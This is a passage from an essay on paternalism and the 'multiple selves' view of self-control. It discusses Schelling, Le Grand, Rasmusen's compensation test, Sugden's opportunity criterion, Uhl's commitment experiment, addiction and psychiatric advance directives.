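Some recent evidence supports him. *Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel, Friese and colleagues, 2026) combined four studies in which 559 people completed a questionnaire about their self-control and repeatedly reported their desires, how far these conflicted with a personal goal, and whether they acted on them. When a desire conflicted with a goal, people with more self-control did not differ significantly from others in how often they gave in. If self-control were mainly a matter of command, one would expect them to give in less. They had weaker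 conflicts, acted more on desires that conflicted with nothing, and felt better on average. Their tendency to save indulgence for harmless occasions was clear in two of the studies, but smaller and not statistically significant in the other two.

So people who manage themselves well don't seem to be constantly overruling a doer. A defender of the planner can reply that the planner may have arranged these people's lives so that temptation seldom comes up. The study can't rule this out, because the researchers measured how strong people's conflicts were but not why some were weak. They also used people's own goals to define a conflict, so they didn't test whether a goal should prevail over a desire.

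### The case for leaving the selves alone

Krügel and Uhl argue that a disagreement between a person's selves, unlike a mistake, gives an outsider nothing to correct. Suppose that on Monday the woman foresees Friday's desire and disapproves of it, and that on Friday she remembers Monday's order and thinks it was silly. She has no false belief on either day. If the manager enforces the order, he sides with her Monday self, and her hungry Friday self loses out. Krügel and Uhl see no reason to call people's preferences less authentic when they are hungry than when they are full.

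Schelling thought an outsider could find it very hard to weigh one self against another, even when the stakes were high. Ostapiuk (2022), in *Weakness of will. The limitations of revealed preference theory*, retells his example of a film about Captain Ahab, who has lost a leg. When the blacksmith comes to cauterise the stump, Ahab begs him not to, and the crew hold him down. Later he is out of pain and seems glad to be alive. Most viewers will side with the crew, but Schelling pointed out that the man who is grateful is no longer in pain and isn't expecting any. He concluded that he didn't know, "not for you and not for me", whether an hour of extreme pain was more than life was worth.

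This doubt doesn't favour restraint, though. If the crew can't know that burning the wound is better for Ahab, they can't know that leaving him alone is better either, and he may die if they do nothing.

Sometimes no rival self objects to the intervention. Thaler once took a bowl of cashews away from dinner guests who were spoiling their appetites, and the guests approved. In other cases the rival may not be a self. Embrey describes a 2004 model by Bernheim and Rangel in which an addict in a "hot" state always takes the drug, whatever the consequences. If this is accurate, the addict in that state isn't expressing a different opinion about what is worth doing, so an outsider who stops him isn't overruling one. The argument against intervening applies only if a person has two selves, each with a point of view, as the woman in the canteen seems to.

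### Does the better strategist deserve to win?

Elster took the sober man to be more authentic than the drunk because only the sober man plans against his other self. Ostapiuk uses a similar idea to choose between selves. The philosopher Richard Holton describes a resolution as an intention people form to resist temptation. In one of Ostapiuk's examples, Janet has resolved to study for an exam, so she turns down an invitation to the pub, but after half an hour at her desk she puts on a film. Ostapiuk thinks her resolution shows what she really wants, and the film shows only what she desired at that moment.

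Janet refused the invitation and gave up an evening with friends, which is good evidence that she cared about the exam and gives her plan some weight. But this doesn't mean that a self gains authority by being able to plan against another, since Uhl's sleepy students could do that too.

The ability also depends on circumstances. The warm boy won every night because he was standing next to the bed when it was time to choose. The cold boy had a plan too, but was too cold to fetch the blanket. If he had kept a spare under the pillow, he would have won, but it would be strange to say that this made him the real Schelling.

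Rasmusen (2012) gives a more alarming example in *Internalities and Paternalism*. Someone could commit himself to climbing Mount Everest without oxygen a year from now, just so he can boast about it at a party tonight. He controls his later self completely, but few people would say that he therefore speaks for that later self.

Elster's example is persuasive for a different reason. Drink impairs judgment, so the drunk can't think clearly enough to plan, and that is a reason to discount what he wants. A hungry woman choosing between an apple and a bar of chocolate can still think clearly. If competence is the real test, it gives us a reason to favour the sober man's wishes over the drunk's, but no reason to favour the woman's choice on Monday over her choice on Friday.

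### Protecting Future Jane

The warm boy and the cold boy alternate, but some selves exist only once. In *Future Imperfect*, Le Grand (2018) imagines Jane, who is 18 and wants to buy cigarettes. Drawing on Parfit and others, he treats Present Jane and Future Jane as separate people. By smoking, Present Jane raises Future Jane's risk of illness. This would be an internality if Jane were one person, but on his view it is an ordinary harm to another person.

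Anyone who sees Present Jane and Future Jane as separate selves will find it hard to object to protecting Future Jane. Even Mill, the classic opponent of paternalism, allowed people to interfere with someone to prevent harm to others. Le Grand also points out that the protection wouldn't be paternalism, because the government wouldn't be trying to benefit Present Jane, so the usual complaint against paternalists wouldn't apply.

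In Le Grand's account, the government negotiates with Present Jane on behalf of Future Jane, who can't be there, rather than simply imposing what Future Jane would want. If the two could meet, Present Jane would hardly accept a tax or a ban without getting something in return. So the government might lend her the money for treatment at a health farm, or pay her not to smoke, and recover the cost by taxing Future Jane.

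Private traders can sometimes arrange something similar. In an example Le Grand adapts from Sugden, Jane inherits a crate of vintage wine that she doesn't much want. Someone who expects her tastes to change buys it cheaply, stores it for some years and sells it back to her at a profit. She agrees to both deals. But nobody can buy Jane's spare health at 18 and sell it back to her at 65, so Le Grand wants the government to imitate the trade.

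Under this bargain, if Future Jane were somebody else, she would be paying another person not to damage her lungs, or repaying a loan that another person took out. This seems acceptable only because she is still Jane. Le Grand therefore has to treat Jane as two people to justify the government's intervention, but as one person to justify charging her for it.

The argument would also give the government a possible reason to interfere with nearly any decision. Almost everything a person does, such as changing careers, having children or taking up climbing, affects her later selves and so could count as harm to somebody else.

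### Would the later self pay?

Rasmusen offers a way to limit such claims. Economists often judge a policy that helps some people and hurts others by asking whether the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. He applies this test to the selves of a single person.

In the present-bias example, taking the chocolate instead of the apple gives the Friday self 5 units of benefit and does a later self 6 units of harm. If each unit is worth one euro, and we leave aside interest and any concern the selves have for each other, the later self could offer the Friday self €5.50 to take the apple. Each would then be 50 cents better off than with the chocolate, so the chocolate fails the test. If the chocolate did only 4 units of harm, the later self would offer at most €4 and the Friday self would want at least €5, so the chocolate would pass.

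Interest matters because the money has to move backwards in time. In Rasmusen's basic model, a ban passes the test if

α > 1 + r

where α is the later harm per unit of present pleasure and r is the interest rate between the two dates. For the chocolate, α is 6/5 = 1.2, so a ban passes as long as the interest is below 20 per cent. Over a few weeks it will be. But over 40 years at 3 per cent a year, one euro grows to about €3.26, and the harm would have to exceed about 16 to outweigh a pleasure of 5.

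The formula doesn't contain β, the measure of present bias, so a pleasure can fail the test even for someone who never changes her mind, such as the woman who always counts later harm at 70 per cent. If her later self counts as a separate party, the manager has a reason to take the chocolate away from her too.

However, the test requires only that the payment *could* leave both selves better off, not that anyone makes it. If the manager removes the chocolate and nobody pays, the Friday self loses 5. Rasmusen shows that half a deal can be worse than none, so the removal can't be defended merely as a step toward a deal that would suit everyone. In his example, Smith has a dog, Jones has a cat, and each would prefer the other's pet. Neither wants both, because the animals would fight. If Smith gives Jones the dog but Jones keeps the cat, both men are worse off than before.

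### When the selves can't trade

The result also depends on whether a transfer between the selves would do any good. If the woman can borrow as much as she likes and has already spent her later self's income, the later self has nothing left to offer. If she saves some money every month, she has chosen to leave it for later, and a payment from her later self would only undo that choice. In both cases, Rasmusen finds that the test no longer supports a ban if she has no present bias. If she does have present bias, an even earlier self may be willing to pay for the ban, which restores the argument for it over a narrower range of harms.

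The test therefore works best for impatient people who would like to borrow more but can't. Rasmusen suggests this is one reason to regulate the vices of the young and the poor, even if they have no less self-control than others.

Rasmusen is uneasy about how the test treats people who save. A man might accept $3,000 from a stranger to give up smoking, and his future self would pay $4,000 for him to quit. But the man won't take his future self's money, because he doesn't want to leave that self short. The test then fails to protect the future self because the man cares about him. Rasmusen prefers to ask whether the winners would pay the planner more for a change than the losers would pay to prevent it. This avoids the problem, but it openly allows one self to lose so that another can gain.

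Counting selves separately has consequences beyond vice. Economists usually object to laws against borrowing because a borrower must think the loan is worth it. But if her later selves have to repay it, her choice shows only that the loan is worth it to her present self. Rasmusen finds that the compensation test can't show a ban on borrowing to be either a gain or a loss.

### The harm runs both ways

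Krügel and Uhl reply to Le Grand with the economist Ronald Coase's argument that such harms are reciprocal. Rasmusen illustrates this with an example from Gary Becker. A husband wants to read in bed, but the light keeps his wife awake. He harms her if he reads, and she harms him if she makes him stop. Who is imposing on whom depends on whether people are entitled to light or to darkness.

The same goes for selves. The woman harms her later self by eating the chocolate on Friday, but anyone who protects that later self harms her Friday self. Krügel and Uhl conclude that deciding which self's claim prevails is a political choice, not an economic one.

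Krügel and Uhl are right that an outsider can't settle the matter just by pointing to a harmed self. But harms that run both ways needn't be equally large. In Becker's example, the wife would pay $10 for darkness and the husband no more than $6 for light, which is a reason to turn off the lamp regardless of who has the right to decide. Likewise, a loss of 6 is larger than a gain of 5. To reject such comparisons, Krügel and Uhl need Schelling's stronger claim that nobody can compare the selves' gains and losses.

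Even if that claim holds, leaving people alone isn't neutral. If the manager does nothing, the decision goes to whichever self is standing at the counter. If nobody had interfered with Schelling's bedding, the warm boy would have won every night. Restraint is one answer to the political question of which self should decide.

Restraint is fairer to selves that alternate than to a self far in the future. On Monday the woman can leave her purse at home for the rest of the week, and on Friday she can borrow the money from a colleague. Both selves can act, and both will have another chance, so restraint gives them room to work things out. Jane at 65 can't do anything about the cigarettes she smoked at 18, so restraint leaves her entirely dependent on her younger self's goodwill.

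### A person as a team

The selves may also be able to act together. Gold (2013), in *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control*, compares self-control to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by being selfish, whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone is selfish than if everyone cooperates.

Suppose that taking a bar of chocolate instead of an apple makes the woman 5 units better off that day and 6 units worse off the following Friday. Whatever she did last week, today's self is 5 units better off taking the chocolate. But if she reasons this way every week, each self after the first gains 5 and loses 6, which leaves her worse off than if they had all taken the apple.

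Gold thinks people can escape by asking a different question. The woman can ask what she should do as a person who lives through all these Fridays, instead of what she should do now. She then looks for the best plan for the whole team and does her part in it. This differs from being kind to her later selves because it changes who she thinks is making the decision.

Gold cites research by Daniel Bartels and colleagues in which people who felt more connected to their later selves were more willing to wait for larger rewards. The researchers also made people more patient by making them feel more connected. Gold admits that feeling connected isn't the same as acting as a team, and that it may have made people more generous towards their later selves instead.

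The best plan for a team can include occasional lapses. Suppose each chocolate bar gives her 5 units of benefit, but the first in a month does 2 units of harm, the second 4, the third 6 and the fourth 8. If she takes the chocolate all four times, the harm cancels the benefit, and she ends up no better off than if she always takes the apple. Two bars a month leave her 4 units better off. A manager who enforced the apple every Friday would therefore do her no more good than one who brought her chocolate every time. This fits Wenzel and colleagues' finding that people with more self-control weren't the ones who never indulged.

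If a person achieves unity by planning, then a plan she made with her whole life in view has more authority over her than a whim after lunch. But somebody still has to decide which plan is best for the team of selves, and Gold leaves open how much weight each self should get. The manager can't tell from an order form whether the order was part of a plan. If he locks the chocolate away, the woman may behave as the plan required, but she won't have done the planning that was supposed to unite her.

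### Is she still the same person?

Before asking which of a person's preferences has authority, Mitrouchev and Buonomo ask the more basic question of what makes her the same person over time. If John today isn't the same person as John last year, it is unclear why either should answer for the other.

They find the simpler rules for choosing a self arbitrary. Always following the present self, or always the first, has no independent justification. Trusting the self of a person's mature years, say from 30 to 40, is also arbitrary, because people can change their minds within that decade and some understand their lives best at 24 or 67.

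So they turn to four philosophical theories of personal identity. They imagine that John first prefers to stay in his academic career and later prefers to drop everything and travel the world.

| Theory | What makes John the same person over time | What it might imply |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | Memories, beliefs, desires and preferences | Leaving was a mistake, if it went against his rational preferences |
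| Physical | The continuity of his body | No clear conclusion |
| Narrative | A story in which he makes sense of his own choices | The career was better for him at first, and travelling was better later |
| Sociological | Social ties, norms and habits | Travelling was better all along, if his values should outweigh social pressure |

Mitrouchev and Buonomo don't think philosophers have settled on any of these theories, and they find the idea of a unified self at least as problematic as the idea of several selves. According to the narrative theory, for example, the story a person tells about her life unites her into one self. But to tell a story about many years of her own life, she must already have existed as one self throughout them, so the theory assumes what it should explain.

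Even if philosophers did agree, their answer wouldn't help the canteen manager. On any of the four theories, the woman on Monday and the woman on Friday are the same person, because she has the same body, nearly all the same memories, the same life story and the same job. Both choices are hers, which is why the manager has a problem. The verdicts about John come from further assumptions, such as that rational preferences count for more or that values should outweigh social pressure. Mitrouchev and Buonomo don't say which choice is best for him.

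Identity matters more over long periods. If Jane at 65 has little in common with Jane at 18, it is more natural to treat the younger Jane's smoking as harm to someone else, but harder to justify making the older Jane pay for the younger one's treatment.

### What the case for restraint still needs

Lecouteux (2021), in *Reconciling normative and behavioural economics*, argues that economists disagree about policy partly because they have different conceptions of the self. This is plausible, but the conceptions don't lead to the policies that Krügel and Uhl's argument might suggest. Le Grand divides a person into several selves and concludes that government should intervene. Sugden treats her as one responsible agent, who regards her past and future actions as her own even if she wouldn't choose them now, and concludes that government should show restraint.

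Sugden argues against intervening from a premise about freedom. Lecouteux explains that Sugden thinks it is good for people to have opportunities to choose, whatever they prefer and whether or not their preferences are consistent. Sugden asks how people with different ideas of a good life can live together, and leaves it to each of them to decide how to live. If we accept his premise, we have a reason to leave the woman alone whether she is one self or several.

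Krügel and Uhl claim only that taking several selves seriously would "likely" lead to a less invasive attitude, and they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to intervene. But they also need to say what that person has to prove. If he has to show that the woman made a mistake, the idea of several selves favours restraint, because it can explain her change of mind without assuming a mistake. But the same idea makes intervention easier to justify if he only has to show that she is seriously harming a later self. A health minister could then justify a heavy tax on cigarettes even if no smoker had ever made a mistake.

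## What may outsiders do when a person's preferences conflict?

Outsiders can sometimes intervene without deciding which of a person's conflicting preferences should prevail. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill describes a man about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Mill argues that seizing the man is no real infringement of his liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires, and he "does not desire to fall into the river".

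The people who grab him don't have to choose between two of his preferences, because he will still want to stay out of the river after they explain why they grabbed him. If the woman in the canteen has conflicting preferences, no explanation will resolve the conflict.

When the bridge is merely risky, Mill thought others should warn the man but not stop him, because only he can judge whether the crossing is worth the risk. He made exceptions for children, the delirious, and people in "some state of excitement or absorption" that keeps them from reflecting properly.

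That last exception could cover nearly everyone at some time of day. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, lists people who are half awake, elated, infatuated, glued to the television or terrified, and thinks each group includes some whose wishes a bystander can safely overrule. But he admits that he chose prejudiced language to bring the easy cases to mind. He also notes that he writes about getting up in the morning only when he is awake, so he doesn't represent the self that would rather stay in bed. Hunger alone shouldn't bring the woman in the canteen under Mill's exception.

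### Measures that name no true preference

The manager can do several things for the woman without deciding which snack she truly wants, though each helps one of her selves more than the other.

The mildest thing an outsider can do is give her information. Mill would let the state require a warning label on poison, because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that it is poisonous. He objected to requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, which would make poison expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get for legitimate uses. In the canteen, the effect of a notice depends on when she reads it. A sign about sugar beside Friday's chocolate favors the plan she made on Monday, while a line on Monday's order form saying that people are hungrier by Friday than they expect favors what she wants on Friday. The manager can use both, which is about as close to neutral as he can get.

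An outsider can also offer the person a commitment device. Schelling's *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* mentions a corporate dining room that serves people only the lunch they ordered that morning. Nobody has to eat there, but the arrangement works only because the staff ignore requests made at noon.

Self-binding devices are hard to maintain without coercing somebody. Sugden, in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, points out that sellers in a competitive market will offer people both ways of binding themselves and ways of escaping. If the canteen locks up its chocolate, a colleague can sell chocolate from a desk drawer. To make the lock effective, the manager may have to forbid a sale that both the buyer and the seller want.

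The law mostly doesn't help a person enforce one of their preferences against another. A reviewer of Schelling's work noted in Partisan Review (1984) that a man can't have his overeating self locked up on a "fat farm" against his will. Mill would probably have approved, since he thought that people who bind themselves to one another should be able to release one another, and that people should be able to withdraw from almost any contract that isn't about money. On this view, a promise to oneself is barely binding, because the same person is both parties and can release herself whenever she likes.

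No rule about commitments is neutral. The manager favours the woman's Monday self if he enforces the request she made that day, and her Friday self if he lets her cancel it on Friday or never offers to enforce it. Tossing a coin would be fair only if the two selves had equally good claims, and he doesn't know that they do.

The same goes for self-exclusion schemes, in which a gambler asks a casino to turn him away for, say, a year. What he wants when he signs the form binds him for the whole year. But he may sign it in remorse after a heavy loss, and remorse can pass just as excitement does. The casino could let him back in early if he asks and still wants to return a week later. That would keep one exciting evening from undoing the ban while letting him act on a settled wish to gamble.

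A cooling-off period either makes people wait before a decision takes effect or lets them cancel it for some time afterwards. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) summarises a principle of the philosopher Joel Feinberg that could justify one. Feinberg would let the state prevent people from harming themselves only if their conduct is substantially involuntary, or if the state must step in temporarily to find out whether it is. A person who still wants to go ahead after having time to reconsider has given fairly good evidence that she means it.

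A cooling-off period can take into account what a person wants in both of her states, but only if it is long enough for her state to change. If the manager makes the woman wait ten minutes for her chocolate, she will be just as hungry, but if he makes her wait until after dinner, she won't want a snack at all. Whoever sets the length of the wait therefore often decides the result.

Requiring both states to agree also favours whatever arrangement is already in place. Suppose young Schelling's parents had let him change his bedding only if he wanted the change both at bedtime and in the middle of the night. The warm boy and the cold boy never agreed, so the extra blanket would have stayed wherever it was when the rule began, either on the bed, as the cold boy wanted, or in the cupboard, as the warm boy wanted.

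### From binding oneself to being bound by others

If many people would bind themselves, a manager may be tempted to bind everyone. Uhl tested how people feel about that in his 2010 experiment on weak paternalism. He offered students in Jena €17.50 to come to the laboratory at 6 a.m. the next day, with the payment falling in steps to €4 after 8.15. Each student named an arrival time, then chose either to bind herself to it and get nothing if she came later, or to stay free to come later for less money.

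Each student also made the same choice for a partner, without knowing what the partner had chosen for herself. The partner had 50 cents to spend on rewarding or punishing the student, and every 10 cents she spent raised or lowered the student's €5 by 50 cents, up to €2.50. She decided in advance what to do if the student bound her and if the student left her free.

Of the 188 students in the analysis, 55 (29 per cent) bound themselves. The table shows the average change these students and the others made to their partner's pay.

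| Students who | If the partner bound them | If the partner left them free |
|---|---|---|
| Bound themselves | +€0.49 | +€0.64 |
| Kept their freedom | −€0.06 | +€1.12 |

The students who bound themselves paid slightly less to a partner who held them to their plan than to one who did not, though the difference could easily be due to chance. If they had cared only about sticking to the plan, they should have paid that partner more. Uhl thinks they liked the result but disapproved of interfering with other people. Their choices for their partners fit this explanation. About 47 per cent of them bound their partner, compared with 14 per cent of the students who had kept their own freedom.

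With only 55 people in the group, Uhl could easily have missed a modest preference either way, and at least half of them gave nothing extra to a partner who bound them. They may also have been judging the partner's guess, since the partner knew whether they were often angry about failing to get up on time but not whether they wanted to be bound. A person can be glad of a restriction without wanting to reward someone for guessing that they would be.

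Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat a taste for self-commitment as permission to bind people. Averaged over all 188 students, someone who bound a stranger could expect a reward of about 10 cents, and someone who left a stranger free could expect about 98 cents. Most of that gap comes from the students who had kept their freedom, and a manager who binds everyone would also restrict people like them. If he only offers the commitment device, those who want it can use it and nobody else is affected.

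Imposed commitments can work better than chosen ones, though. Uhl describes a study by Ariely and Wertenbroch in which students who set their own binding deadlines for three pieces of coursework got lower grades than students whose lecturers had spaced the deadlines evenly. Nobody asked the second group for their view of the deadlines. If they wanted good grades both at the start and at the end of term, the lecturers served a stable aim, which makes this case closer to Mill's bridge example than to the canteen example.

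### Judging institutions by opportunities

Sugden judges institutions by whether they give each person the opportunity to satisfy whatever preferences she wants to act on when she has to choose. He would therefore stop asking which snack the woman prefers. By this opportunity criterion, a canteen that sells apples and chocolate is better for her than one that sells only apples, whichever she will take on Friday. The criterion doesn't rank an apples-only canteen against a chocolate-only one, since neither offers everything the other does.

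In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden compares this to choosing a pension at 30. You don't know whether at 75 you will want a world cruise, a carer or a large bequest for stray dogs, but you can already tell that a larger pension is better than a smaller one. A financial adviser can say so without any opinion about what matters in your life.

This removes the need to find a true preference, but the criterion favours whatever the woman prefers when she chooses, so it isn't neutral between Monday and Friday. Sugden gives no value to opportunities to restrict one's later opportunities, so by his measure the woman gains nothing when the manager offers her a lock. He concedes that some people do want to be bound, for instance against an impulse to take something harmful and addictive, and that he may have to amend the criterion for them, but he regards such cases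 as exceptional.

Uhl's figures partly fit this, since 71 per cent of the students kept their freedom. But Sugden wants a criterion that every citizen can accept as representing her interests, and 29 per cent is a lot of exceptions. His better reply is that he is mainly concerned with the many people whose choices vary for no particular reason and who don't want to be bound. Giving them more options and no supervision does seem a sensible policy.

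Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, accepts much of Sugden's case against hidden true preferences but denies that it forces economists to stop judging the options themselves. She judges options by the more basic desires from which people form their preferences, such as wanting to be healthy or to enjoy their food. An economist can then rank two options when one clearly serves a person's desires better, and otherwise leave them unranked, as Bernheim and Rangel's criterion does.

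Sugden answers that people's sense of what matters to them may change from moment to moment as much as their choice of snack does. For example, the woman may care more about health on Monday and more about pleasure on Friday. The disagreement makes little difference to the canteen, because neither side would say that she truly wants the apple.

Thoma's approach is more useful when someone has made a mistake. Sugden discusses an example of Bernheim's in which Norma hears that a red box contains apples and a yellow one pears. She misremembers and picks the yellow box, thinking it contains bananas. She would have taken the red one if she had looked inside. Thoma can say that the red box was better for her, and even Sugden thinks that such a judgement may be unobjectionable. Thoma is less sure that anyone should act on it. She asks why we should defer to people when they are wrong about what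 is good for them, but not when they are wrong about how to get it.

### Grounds other than welfare

One can also defend an intervention without claiming that it gives people what they want. Lecouteux thinks such a defence may succeed where the appeal to true preferences fails. One could argue, for instance, that the intervention prevents harm to a later self, such as the older Oscar in Lecouteux's example, whose younger self saved too little. But favouring the later self can also harm the earlier one.

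Lecouteux's other ground is autonomy. Following the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, he suggests that a person chooses and carries out her life as well as experiencing it. If influences she doesn't notice keep ruining her plans, she isn't fully governing herself, whatever she truly prefers. He would teach people about these influences and give them the means to make and enforce commitments.

This is a good argument for offering the woman a lock, but a weak one for imposing it. If she knows that hunger changes what she wants and takes the chocolate anyway, she is governing herself on Friday as much as she was on Monday. Only someone who thinks autonomy means keeping to plans would disagree, and that view again favours the earlier self.

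Consent might also justify overriding a person's preferences. Hédoin argues that reasonable people who know their own failings could agree to a collective rule that will sometimes do this. In his view, selves can have preferences, but only a whole person can have values, and people would agree to the rule as whole persons. Dworkin gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Since we know we are liable to depression, we might all agree to let others prevent a suicide for a short time while they find out whether depression is the cause and try to treat it.

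Consent is persuasive when people have actually given it. If they only *would* give it, with suitable knowledge and motives, we are again imagining an improved version of them. A real vote, however, also binds the people who opposed the measure. Schelling asks whether a majority may ban dessert in a dining room to discipline themselves. The majority have asked for the ban, but those who voted against it would lose dessert because other people lack self-control.

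### Addiction

Schelling describes a smoker as two people who take turns being in charge. One wants a cigarette whenever he is in charge, and the other wants never to smoke, no matter who is in charge. Suppose the smoker asks a friend on Sunday not to give him cigarettes, then begs her for one on Tuesday. She has to take a side, because she must either hand it over or refuse.

A government has slightly more options. It could let shops sell cigarettes and also keep a register of smokers who have asked shops to refuse them. But smokers who never sign the register can still buy cigarettes whenever they crave one, so for them the government has favored the craving over any wish to quit.

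The friend has a good reason to refuse on Tuesday, because the smoker asked her to and knew from past cravings that he would beg. She doesn't have to believe that the man who asked is his real self. But his request shouldn't bind her forever. Schelling thinks some attempts to quit are so hopeless that giving up is better than struggling on. If the smoker tells her, when he isn't craving a cigarette, that he has had enough of trying, she should release him.

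Overruling smokers who haven't asked for help is harder to justify. Hédoin describes a proposal by Chaloupka and colleagues for how American regulators should count the costs and benefits of cigarette warning labels. Some people who started smoking regularly before 18 will quit because of the labels. Chaloupka and colleagues would count the benefits to these people but subtract nothing for the pleasure they give up.

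We don't need a theory of true preferences to doubt that a boy of 16 freely chose to become a smoker. But he may be 50 when he sees the label. If he has enjoyed smoking for decades and knows the risks, he loses something when he stops, even if he is right to stop. If addiction has kept him smoking since he was 16, his age when he started is a reason to give his lost pleasure less weight, but it doesn't always justify ignoring that pleasure.

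Lack of competence is a more direct ground for intervening, at least with an addict in the "hot" state that Bernheim and Rangel describe. Dworkin mentions that, to preserve people's ability to choose later, one might also keep them from taking mind-destroying drugs, much as Mill refused to let people sell themselves into slavery. Neither argument covers an ordinary smoker, who can usually wait until a meeting ends to smoke and can explain clearly why he wants a cigarette.

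### Psychiatric advance directives

A psychiatric advance directive is a document in which someone says, while she is well, how she wants doctors to treat her if she becomes ill. In a "Ulysses contract", she asks them to treat her even if she refuses at the time. Suppose a woman who has had several episodes of mania signs such a contract because she knows that in the next one she will feel wonderful, refuse medication and give away her savings. When the mania returns, she tells her doctors to ignore the contract.

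The doctors can't stay neutral either, because they must either treat her, as she wanted when she signed, or hold back, as she wants now. Krügel and Uhl's default of leaving people alone would here mean siding with her refusal.

If the mania has left her unable to understand the treatment or weigh its consequences, the doctors can follow the directive because she is not competent to decide. Mill allowed for this when he exempted the delirious. The doctors need only claim that she could make this decision when she signed and can't make it now, not that she is more herself when she is well. Her earlier episodes matter too, because without them she would not have known what she was deciding about.

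But she may want them to act sooner, while she still understands the decision but disagrees with it, because the savings may be gone by the time she loses that ability. Both of her selves are then competent, so the doctors can't use competence to choose between them. Schelling asks whether, after we promise to frustrate a friend and he releases us, we may "keep our promise against his express wishes". Sugden's criterion doesn't support keeping it, since it places no value on her chance to bind herself. Lecouteux's idea of autonomy gives some support, since the contract is her own way of protecting a life she has chosen.

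The case for enforcing the contract is strongest if she foresaw this very refusal, the treatment is short and does no lasting harm, and she can cancel the contract whenever she is well. The self who objects then loses fairly little. If she thanks the doctors afterwards, that is welcome but not conclusive, because, as Schelling argued about Captain Ahab, the person who gives thanks is no longer the one who has to go through the treatment.

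Even when only the earlier self was competent, her instructions may not be decisive. The review in Partisan Review mentions another agreement the law won't enforce, in which someone asks to be put to death if her mind deteriorates. She may have been thinking clearly when she signed it, and she may later be no more competent than a patient with severe mania. Yet if she pleads to live, hardly anyone would think her signature entitles a doctor to kill her. People who can no longer make decisions can still be harmed, so the doctor has to consider how carrying out the agreement would affect the patient as she is now.
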